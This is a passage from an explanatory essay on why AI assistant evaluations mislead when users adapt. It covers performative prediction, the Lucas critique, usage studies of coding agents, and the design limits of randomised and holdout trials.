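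None of these rates shows whether users are better off. Per 1,000 tasks, the old system completed 855 easy ones and 40 hard ones, while the new system completes 485 easy ones and 300 hard ones. If failures do no harm, the new system delivers more value as long as a finished hard task is worth more than about 1.4 easy ones. The number of tasks users bring may also have changed. If they still bring 900 easy tasks but now bring 900 hard ones instead of 100, the new system completes 1,413 tasks, compared with 895 for the old one.

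### Best for its own data, or only stable

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change what they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's average loss on those data is its *performative risk*:

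PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss on one case. This has the same form as the own-situation score L(p, R(p)). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that adversarial attacks fit the same framework.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data changes nothing.

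This example, simplified from Perdomo and colleagues, shows the difference. A model forecasts the chance of an event, and the true chance is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast. The loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | True chance that results | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

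The optimal forecast is nearly 7 percentage points too high. It still has the lower loss because it makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict. A developer who retrained on the resulting data would lower the forecast to 76.7%, expecting the loss to fall to 0.179. But the true chance would then drop to 75.3%, and the loss would rise to 0.186. With further retraining, the forecast would settle at 75%.

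Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Without those conditions, it may never settle. In the example from the first section, the tester always sends the requests on which the policy not in use would do better, so a developer who kept switching to the policy that did best on the latest requests would alternate between A and B forever.

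Retraining that settles on one model can give worse results than retraining that keeps alternating between models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk, which is the expected loss on the data a model produces once deployed. The developer would get no warning, because data from a stable model can't show that the model isn't optimal, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains. Finding a better model requires trying another one and seeing how people respond.

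Comparing assistants by performative risk also requires a sensible loss. If the loss is the failure rate, the old assistant has a lower risk than the new one, 10.5% compared with 21.5%. An assistant so bad at hard tasks that nobody brought it any would have an even lower risk, about 5%. The loss therefore has to include the tasks that users give up on or do by hand.

### The Lucas critique

Economists made a similar point decades earlier. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to fitting equations to past economic data and using them to simulate new policies. The equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy, and people will decide differently under a new one. Lucas said little in the argument was new, and credited Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight.

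In one of his examples, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand for their own goods. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. If people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%, so it looks from the data as if a government can raise output by raising inflation. But if it keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

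Lucas accepted that such equations could forecast the next few quarters well, but denied that this made them reliable for choosing policies. Similarly, replaying old conversations may accurately predict a new model's first weeks, but not what happens once users have learned what it can do.

He thought people's responses were easier to predict when a policy was a lasting rule that they understood. This suggests that participants in a trial will behave more as they would after a launch if they know which system they have and expect to keep it. However, they may then react to the system's name, which blind trials prevent.

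### What users change

Recent studies by AI developers show large changes in the tasks people give AI systems. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, had a model estimate how long requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated to take eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

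Heavier use could explain part of this, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one long one. If every request had the same chance of being long, tripling the number of requests would raise 35.4% to 73%. Explaining the eight-hour figure this way would take about 14 times as many requests, so the mix of tasks has probably changed too. The group of users also changed, because Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

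Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on freelance prices, rose by 27%. Success rates from the start and end of this period would therefore be measured on different mixes of work.

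These studies can't separate the effect of better models from changes in the products and their users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

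People also check the work differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve less in advance and step in more when something goes wrong. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a laboratory study, found that the odds of participants choosing to delegate more rose by 22% with each successive task, although their trust showed no similar trend. They may have delegated more because they were learning the task or getting tired.

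Delegation can rise or fall over time. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people were handing over whole tasks more often across a wide range of occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks didn't cause the increase. But Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found a slight shift back towards collaboration in its chat product. People who had signed up at least six months earlier also delegated less than newer users.

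The product around a model can matter as much as the model. According to the June edition of Anthropic's index (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions involved more delegation even when both products used the same model. People choose which product to use, so some of that gap may come from differences between users.

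Jahani and colleagues found that adapting prompts helps only if the model can use the extra detail. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no measurably better on DALL-E 2 than the prompts DALL-E 2 users had written. The model accounts for 51% of the improvement when the model changes first, but would therefore account for about 88% if the prompts changed first. Automatically rewriting people's prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often by adding details they hadn't asked for.

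Users also choose between models, so comparing success rates from ordinary use can be unfair to the stronger model if they give it harder tasks. In the March data, people used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. Conversations with long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those with newer users, and 3 to 4 points more often after adjusting for the task and other factors. Practice may explain the difference, but people who had poor results may also have left. Either way, a product with many long-standing users has an advantage over a new rival.

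### What a randomised trial can miss

Assigning users to systems at random removes these advantages, apart from chance differences. Each group then adapts to the system it receives, so the difference between the groups' results estimates the total effect of switching, including changes in behaviour. In the opening example, a trial that ran long enough would produce the 89.5% and 78.5% figures, along with the shift towards hard tasks that explains them.

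Splitting users between two systems works only if one person's system doesn't affect another person's results. Suppose a new assistant directly raises success by 4 points. It also teaches people better ways to describe their problems, which they pass on to others. These tips also work on the old assistant, and they would add 6 points if everyone had the new one. If half the users have the new assistant, and tips spread in proportion, both groups gain 3 points from the tips. The trial then shows a gain of 4 points, although a full launch would bring 10.

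Competition can make a trial overstate the benefit of giving everyone an assistant. If an assistant writes better job applications, a trial might find that 12% of its users get hired, compared with 8% of the others. If everyone had the assistant and the number of jobs stayed the same, 10% would get hired and nobody would gain on average.

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports a direct test of this problem. Two simultaneous experiments evaluated the same sharing strategy on separate sets of users of a social platform. The experiment that randomised whole clusters of connected users showed a statistically significant gain in the share who returned, while the one that randomised individuals showed little more than noise.

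Workplace trials face the same difficulty. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month experiment in which 66 large firms gave randomly chosen workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on more than 6,000 workers, found that access cut the time spent reading email by 7%. Time in meetings did not fall similarly, even though workers used Copilot most often to summarise them. People can read email faster on their own, but shortening meetings requires the cooperation of colleagues, many of whom did not have Copilot. Workers without Copilot could use other AI tools, such as ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding Copilot rather than the effect of having any AI.

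Participants may also refuse to go without the better system. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran two trials in which software developers proposed tasks and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the second trial said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

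If a developer withholds even one task from a trial, the trial can miss a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer has five two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 30 hours to 12, but if the developer withholds the long task, the measured benefit is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the gains from AI, though it also paid participants less than before, which may have affected who took part.

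Attackers create a different problem because they can look for the weaker system. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts a day, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success against the old system and a 10% chance against the new one. During a trial, they open accounts until they get the old system, then send all their attempts there. The trial records about 200 successful attacks a day on the old system and none on the new one. After a full launch, they can attack only the new system, and about 100 attempts a day succeed. The new system halves the number of successful attacks, but the trial results suggested that it would stop all of them.

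### Larger groups and longer trials

Different designs deal with different problems, and each one relies on an assumption that the evaluator should check.

| Design | What it helps with | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise groups, such as teams or firms | Users who influence colleagues | Little influence passes between groups |
| Randomise regions | Local competition and word of mouth | Users and attackers don't cross borders |
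| Switch everyone between systems by time period | Competition within each period | Effects end when the period ends |
| Keep a random group on the old system for months (a long-run holdout) | Slow changes in habits | People stay in the group and can't get the new system elsewhere |

Randomising groups makes results less precise, because people in one group tend to resemble each other. With groups of m people, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

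1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between members' results. With 50 people per group and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 10,000 users provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. In the trials reported in *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (2025), the variance grew by more than 30%. There are usually even fewer regions than groups, so one unusual region can distort the result.

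Switching all users between systems by time period prevents attackers from choosing which system to attack, though they can wait to attack until the weaker one is running. The design suits effects that fade quickly but works badly for habits, because someone who learns to delegate during the new system's week may continue during the old system's week. Excluding data from the first days of each period helps only if the habit fades within those days.

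A holdout gives habits time to form, but doesn't stop users from influencing each other. In the tips example, a small holdout group would hear nearly all of the tips from everyone else, so the trial would still show a gain of only 4 points. Evaluators who expect both problems can hold out whole firms or regions. Keeping people on an older system for months also has a downside, especially if the new one is safer.

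METR is considering two changes to its study design. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from holding any back, but would also hide changes in the tasks they choose. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. However, more of the developers who value AI most might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

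An evaluator can combine a holdout with a same-situation comparison by sampling tasks from both groups and running both systems on each sample. In the opening example, this would fill in all four cells of the table. It works best for tasks that users can state in a single request, because these avoid the problems of replaying conversations.
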